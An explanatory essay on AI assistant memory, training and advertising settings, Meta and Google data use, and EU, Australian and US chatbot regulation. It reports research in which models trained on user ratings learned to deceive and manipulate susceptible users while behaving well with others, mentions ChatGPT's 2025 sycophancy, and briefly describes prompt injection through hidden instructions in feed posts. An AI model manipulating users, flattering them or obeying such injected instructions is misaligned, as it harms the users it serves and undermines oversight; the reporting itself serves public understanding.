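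### Asking an assistant not to flatter

A user who dislikes flattery can write a custom instruction against it. The April 2025 failure offers a little evidence that this could help. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, to reduce much of the harm quickly. Custom instructions reach the model in a similar way, so they may have some effect too. But OpenAI still withdrew the update, so it evidently didn't consider the new instructions enough.

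An instruction's effect may also fade during a long conversation. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, adding a user's profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation about maths and science separated the profile from the question (3.87 points instead of 6.97). An instruction not to flatter might fade in the same way unless the software repeats it near each question, so repeating it just before an important question would be a sensible precaution.

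### Keeping chats out of training

Turning off memory and opting out of training are separate choices. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information for training while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users can turn this setting off and keep the remembered information.

Gemini ties training to other features. Its "Keep activity" setting saves a user's chats and allows Google to train on them. Someone who turns it off keeps future chats out of training but loses Personal Intelligence and Gemini's connections to some apps, including Gmail. EDRi objected to the same kind of bundling on YouTube.

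Opting out also has exceptions. If someone with Keep activity off sends Google feedback, Google can use the last 24 hours of their chats to improve its services and may keep them for up to three years. Staff may review some chats for safety regardless of the setting. If reviewers have already seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, but disconnects it from the user's account.

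Under Meta's new terms, people in the EU and UK can object to some uses of their information for AI training, according to *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026). Objecting may matter a good deal for privacy, but it will hardly change the answers people get, because it removes only a tiny share of the training data and the model still learns from everyone else's.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

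OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. The advertisements appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, separate systems choose the advertisements, which don't influence the answers. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, not people's conversations.

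Free users can choose how much the advertising system draws on, or avoid advertisements altogether.

| Choice | What can determine the advertisements | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads, with past chats and memory | The current chat, earlier chats, memories and reactions to ads | Nothing in usage limits |
| Personalised ads, without past chats and memory | The current chat and reactions to ads | Nothing in usage limits |
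| Personalisation off | The current chat, plus basics such as language and general location | Nothing in usage limits |
| Ad-free version of the Free plan | No advertisements | Some messages each day, and possibly tools such as image generation |
| Plus or Pro subscription | No advertisements | The subscription fee |

OpenAI's screenshot of the settings shows both personalisation switches on. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, personalised advertisements are not available at first.

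These controls are more flexible than many of those on feeds. Someone can let ChatGPT remember their job and diet to improve its answers, but stop the advertising system from using those memories. With personalisation off, ChatGPT still shows advertisements based on the current conversation, in which the user may reveal a lot. Someone who asks about flights to Lisbon could still see an advertisement for a hotel there. OpenAI says it doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or in temporary chats.

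The ad-free Free plan is unusual because people can refuse advertising without paying. In exchange, they get lower limits, and when they reach one, ChatGPT may show a banner with a button to turn advertisements back on. YouTube's blank home page has a similar button, but ChatGPT's appears when someone is trying to finish a task. Many people would probably press it, even if they had meant to keep advertisements off.

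Advertising could also give companies a reason to prolong conversations, since more answers create more space for advertisements. OpenAI says "We don't optimize for time spent" and that it puts users' trust before revenue, but users have no setting that enforces this. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* an expert's warning that Meta would next design bots that keep people talking.

### Meta's use of AI chats

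Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show them. In October, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta began doing this in most regions on 16 December 2025.

Meta told users "You're in Control" and pointed them to Ads Preferences and its feed controls. These let people adjust what they see, but Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can't opt out of Meta's use of their AI chats.

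Meta says it doesn't use chats about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show people advertisements. It made no such promise about choosing posts for the feed, so a conversation about an illness might still affect the videos someone sees. People can also keep their WhatsApp chats with the assistant from affecting Facebook and Instagram by not linking their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts. If Meta really can't access Incognito Chats, it shouldn't be able to use those for advertising either. Both options limit what Meta learns, but neither stops it from using ordinary chats.

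A user's own choices can't cover everything. Naidu (2025) writes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised privacy policy also applies to information that other people give Meta AI about a user. Someone who never uses the assistant could still appear in a friend's conversation with it.

Data also flows from the feed to the assistant. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes how someone who asks for a family outing idea might get a suggestion based on their home location, the concert videos they have watched and what the assistant remembers about their family. The assistant remembers details only from one-to-one chats. Users can delete these details, but that doesn't remove the interests Meta has inferred from what they do on its apps.

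In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to personalise its assistant and feeds. People can turn off this use, but Meta will still collect the data (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*).

Meta's users therefore now have to consider the feed and the assistant together. Someone who switches to Instagram's chronological feed may still see advertisements based on what they told the assistant, and the assistant may still draw on videos they watched before.

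### Google's changing position

Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements and will tell users clearly if that changes. But Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* that, under an October 2026 privacy policy update, insights from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine.

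Google may also start using Gemini conversations for advertising. A job advertisement from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, points to such plans (Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*), but it is weak evidence of what Google will launch or when. Google has promised to announce any change, but that promise does not include a way to opt out. Meta also notified its users but gave them no way to turn the feature off.

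## Whether feed opt-outs would suit AI assistants

Some feed controls would work well in an AI assistant, but others would have nothing to act on. A feed arranges posts that other people have written, so a user can ask for the same posts in a different order. An assistant writes a new answer to each question, so there is no unranked version to go back to.

### A counterpart for each control

| Feed control | Nearest counterpart in an assistant | Main difference |
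|---|---|---|
| Option without profiling | Memory, past chats and connected apps switched off | The current conversation may still reveal a lot |
| Chronological feed | None | Words that the model has yet to write have no neutral order |
| Lasting default | A setting that stays off in every chat and on every device | Many people want memory for some subjects only |
| Time limit | A break reminder or daily cap | It interrupts useful tasks as well as idle chat |
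| Autoplay switch | A switch for the offers that end many answers | Some follow-up questions improve the next answer |
| Stated preference | Custom instructions | The model has to interpret them |

The option without profiling transfers best to AI assistants, although people often reveal more in one conversation than in an hour of scrolling. A very strict version would also stop the assistant from drawing inferences within the current chat, so it couldn't simplify an explanation for someone whose questions show that they are a beginner.

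A chronological feed works because every post has a timestamp that doesn't depend on the platform's predictions. An assistant's closest equivalent would be a plain list of web pages, but a search engine would already have ranked those. The trials on Facebook, Instagram and X therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if people gave up a personalised assistant. Compliance would also be harder to check, because people can see whether a feed is in time order but can't tell from a single answer whether a profile influenced it.

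Daily time limits make more sense for companion chatbots, which people use for company, than for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people often open to finish a task. A limit on ChatGPT would interrupt someone halfway through a tax return as well as someone chatting late at night. For general assistants, a setting that turns off closing offers ("Shall I draft the email too?") might work better, because the conversation could then end once the user had what they came for.

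### One question, two answers

The woman in the earlier example asks an assistant whether to lend her brother money again. In this invented version, the assistant remembers that she has to pay a deposit on a flat in March and that she has complained about her brother in several chats.

A woman asks an AI assistant whether to lend a man money. With memory on, the assistant tells her to refuse, because she needs the money for her deposit and he has let her down before. With memory off, it tells her that the decision depends on whether she can manage without the money and whether he repaid the last loan. It adds that if she does lend it, they should agree on a repayment date in writing.

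The first answer is shorter and more specific. The deposit ought to affect her decision, and she might not have thought to mention it. But the claim that he let her down is her own opinion, typed in anger, and the assistant now presents it as advice. Her chats may also leave out that he repaid the last loan in full, since she had no reason to complain about that.

She could have added the deposit to her question in one sentence. Removing the effect of her complaints would be much harder, because she can't see how they changed the answer. This is a good reason to let users request a second answer that doesn't use memory, as Gemini does.

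Memory is most useful when people don't know which facts matter. Someone who asks for a cold remedy may not realise that some decongestants raise blood pressure. An assistant that remembers they take blood pressure tablets could warn them, while one without memory would have to ask about their medication.

An assistant could also keep useful facts and discard grievances. Claude already treats sensitive subjects differently from other memories, so a company could presumably treat opinions about other people differently too. A setting like this might suit more users than a single switch for all memory.

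### Whether an assistant needs an opt-out at all

The case for an opt-out on feeds depends on the gap between what people click and what they say they want. That gap should be smaller with an assistant, because the user starts by asking for something. A feed picks posts the user didn't ask for, while an assistant that remembers a user's job and allergies is mostly helping with a request.

But an assistant can also learn things that make a person easier to influence. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability depends on circumstances, such as financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness. People tell an assistant about these directly, whereas a feed has to infer them from behaviour. A company that sells advertising or wants longer conversations has a reason to use this information.

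As with feeds, choosing the default setting is a harder question. Turning memory off by default would protect people who never open the settings, but many would have to repeat themselves without knowing why. Asking each user to choose after a few weeks, when they have seen what the assistant remembers, might be fairer than either default.

### What the switch leaves in the model

Memory settings don't change the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds to text. With memory off, a model may still flatter people it has no information about, as the models in the student study described earlier often did.

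In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as booking travel and giving advice. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. Adding safety training or an automated judge helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

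Simulated users are easier to exploit than real ones, and companies don't train their assistants on user ratings alone. But the experiment shows why a low average rate of bad answers can be misleading. It also suggests that if training teaches a model to treat susceptible people differently, a memory profile may help it identify them. Switching memory off would remove some of the clues to who is susceptible, but it wouldn't undo what the model learned in training.

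Feeds have a milder version of this problem. Someone on a chronological feed still sees posts written to do well in the ranking, but can at least unfollow the people who write them. An assistant's user would need a different model, such as one trained without user ratings. Keeping two models up to date would be expensive, and the second could have its own flaws.

Opting out of training could make the model worse for the people who opt out. Suppose 100 users rate answers, of whom 60 prefer agreeable answers and 40 prefer frank ones. If half of the second group opt out, the share of remaining users who prefer agreeable answers rises from 60% to 75%. Nobody knows whether people who prefer frank answers are more likely to opt out. If they are, a company could correct for this by giving more weight to the underrepresented group, but only if it knew who had opted out.

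### ChatGPT as a search engine under EU law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold. This figure covers the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

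The designation clearly covers search, but how far it covers ordinary conversation is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat function does not always search the web and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They think the chat function might count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to include it when assessing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections. Vetted researchers will be able to request data to study such risks.

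Article 38 applies to very large search engines as well as platforms. When ChatGPT searches the web, it chooses which sources to use and which to put first, much as a recommender system does. If Article 38 covers this, OpenAI must offer a version in which these choices don't depend on a profile of the user. OpenAI could argue that users already get one by turning off memory or opening an unpersonalised temporary chat. Article 38 would probably not cover an answer that the model writes without searching, such as the advice about the brother.

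Even for search, users might not get a lasting switch like the one the Dutch court ordered Meta to provide, because that order relied on Articles 25 and 27, which are rules for online platforms. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposes treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, partly because it offers custom applications. If regulators adopted that view, OpenAI might have to follow the platform rules for at least those applications.

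Auditors could test an assistant's non-profiling option with twin accounts, as they could on a feed. But an assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so they would have to repeat each question and compare averages. In the student study, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the user's side in roughly 75% of answers with a profile and 30% without one. Auditors would need about 15 answers from each account to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level. They would need about 600 from each to detect a difference between 29% and 22%.

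### New European proposals

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would fill some of these gaps. The DSA's ban on deceptive design applies only to online platforms, but the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It would cover an assistant that tricked people into turning memory back on. The proposal would also stop traders from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data such as health or religion, a rule that currently applies only to platforms. OpenAI already keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, but it could change that policy at any time.

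The off switch for addictive features would cover interactions with AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong conversations, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft. A user could presumably turn off a chatbot's pleas not to leave. The switch would not necessarily affect memory, since an assistant can remember a user's job without pretending to be their friend.

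The Commission's proposed KIDS Act goes further for children. Companion chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and so would general chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only over time. A short test before release would probably miss it. A company could give some volunteers a less intimate version for several months and compare their reliance on it with that of volunteers using the standard version.

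Neither proposal is law yet. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, write that the Digital Fairness Act should fully apply by 2030 at the latest. The KIDS Act and the DSA would take precedence wherever they overlap with it.

### Chatbot laws in Australia and the United States

Australia's Digital Duty of Care covers AI chatbots as well as social media, and sets specific duties to protect under-18s from harmful material, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The government has presented letting users choose their feed as a measure for social media, so that measure will probably not give people a choice about an assistant's memory. The government has also proposed banning chatbots that try to create "emotional intimacy", which critics call censorship (TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots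 that create ‘emotional intimacy’*).

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Connecticut, and notes that California's lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. California requires companion chatbots to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours, so a teenager who chats for slightly less than three hours every night might never see the reminder. New York requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that.

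These laws mostly regulate what a chatbot does to people who may be in danger. They don't give an ordinary adult the right to an assistant that ignores their past conversations. For now, the memory switches in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude depend largely on company policy and general privacy law.

### Changing the model or changing the provider

A duty on providers can cover the training that users can't switch off. For example, a law could require companies to measure sycophancy before each release, with and without memory, and publish the results. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy in April 2025. DSA Observatory favours tackling the source of harmful design, which it says is providers' commercial interests. It also argues that the DSA's rules on risks and deceptive design give consumers no concrete rights against platforms. The Dutch case is a partial counterexample, because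 Bits of Freedom won an order based on the ban on deceptive design.

Regulators would have to decide how much agreement is too much, though. A company that feared fines for flattery might train its assistant to find fault with good plans. Publishing comparable test results carries less of this risk than setting a legal limit.

Published results would also help people choose between assistants. In the stress test at Meta, a user profile barely affected one model but made another far more agreeable, so switching models may have more effect than changing a setting. But few people read research papers before choosing an assistant, and these results go out of date whenever a company releases a new model.

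An assistant's memory makes it harder to switch to another. After two years, it may hold details of a user's family, work and tastes that the user would have to give a new assistant again. EU data protection law lets people move data between services if they provided it themselves, but this may not include what a company has inferred about them. Exporting saved memories as plain text would make switching easier, and users could delete old complaints from the file before importing it elsewhere.

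### Assistants that filter feeds

An assistant could also help people opt out of engagement optimisation on other platforms. A user might ask it to read their Instagram feed each evening and show them only news from friends, in time order. An assistant that reads the screen might keep working after a redesign, unlike a browser extension that looks for the feed's place in the page's code. It could also handle requests that no platform offers as a setting, such as hiding diet videos but keeping recipes.

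The platform might object, as Facebook did to Unfollow Everything, but a recent American ruling weakens one of its possible legal arguments. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at William Fry, reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a preliminary injunction Amazon had obtained against a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The court held that, on the evidence so far, the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-access law.

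That reasoning could help someone whose assistant reads their Facebook feed. But the ruling concerned a preliminary order in a shopping case, and it does not settle whether a platform can enforce terms that ban automated access. Meta could still block the agent or close the user's account.

The assistant's company would also become the new gatekeeper. If it sells advertising, it may want to favour posts about its advertisers' products. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act deals with the same conflict of interest in shopping. People would choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, only before some, or never. But if a merchant pays the agent's provider, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation regardless of that choice. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty.

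That duty would apply to contracts, not to the choice of posts. Extending it to feeds would be reasonable, but asking users to confirm every sponsored post would be too disruptive. A simpler rule would forbid filter providers from accepting payment to place posts, or at least require them to label paid posts. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use AI agents.

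There is also a security risk, because a malicious post could contain hidden instructions that an assistant mistakes for the user's. An assistant with full access to an account could then send messages or reveal private ones. A filter should therefore have permission to read the feed but not to post, buy or change settings. It would still see posts by the user's friends, who never agreed to share them with an AI company.

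### One refusal for every service

Someone who uses three assistants and four social networks may have to find more than a dozen settings for memory, training, advertising and feeds. Global Privacy Control is a model for replacing many of these choices with one. Some browsers and extensions have this setting, which adds a signal to each web page request that the user does not want the site to sell their data or share it for advertising.

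An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites had no general legal duty to obey it and most ignored it. Global Privacy Control has legal force in California and several other states. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a Californian case partly over its failure to honour such signals. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

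The current signal does little about assistants because it mainly restricts data that passes between companies. It would not stop ChatGPT from using its memories, or Meta from using its AI chats to choose advertisements on Instagram. It might reduce the information about a user's activity that other websites send to Meta and that Meta now uses to personalise its assistant.

A broader signal could mean "do not personalise". A feed would then open on its non-profiling option, and an assistant would leave memory off. The law would have to define the response for each kind of service, because a company could otherwise claim to comply by turning off something trivial. It would also need a rule for exceptions. If someone sends the signal but then turns on memory in Claude, the more specific choice should override the signal, but only in Claude.

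Most people use feeds through phone apps, which a browser signal doesn't reach. But California will soon require operating systems to send apps a user's age bracket, and a phone could presumably send an opt-out from personalisation in the same way. This would make opting out much easier, though it would have no effect on how a company had trained its model.
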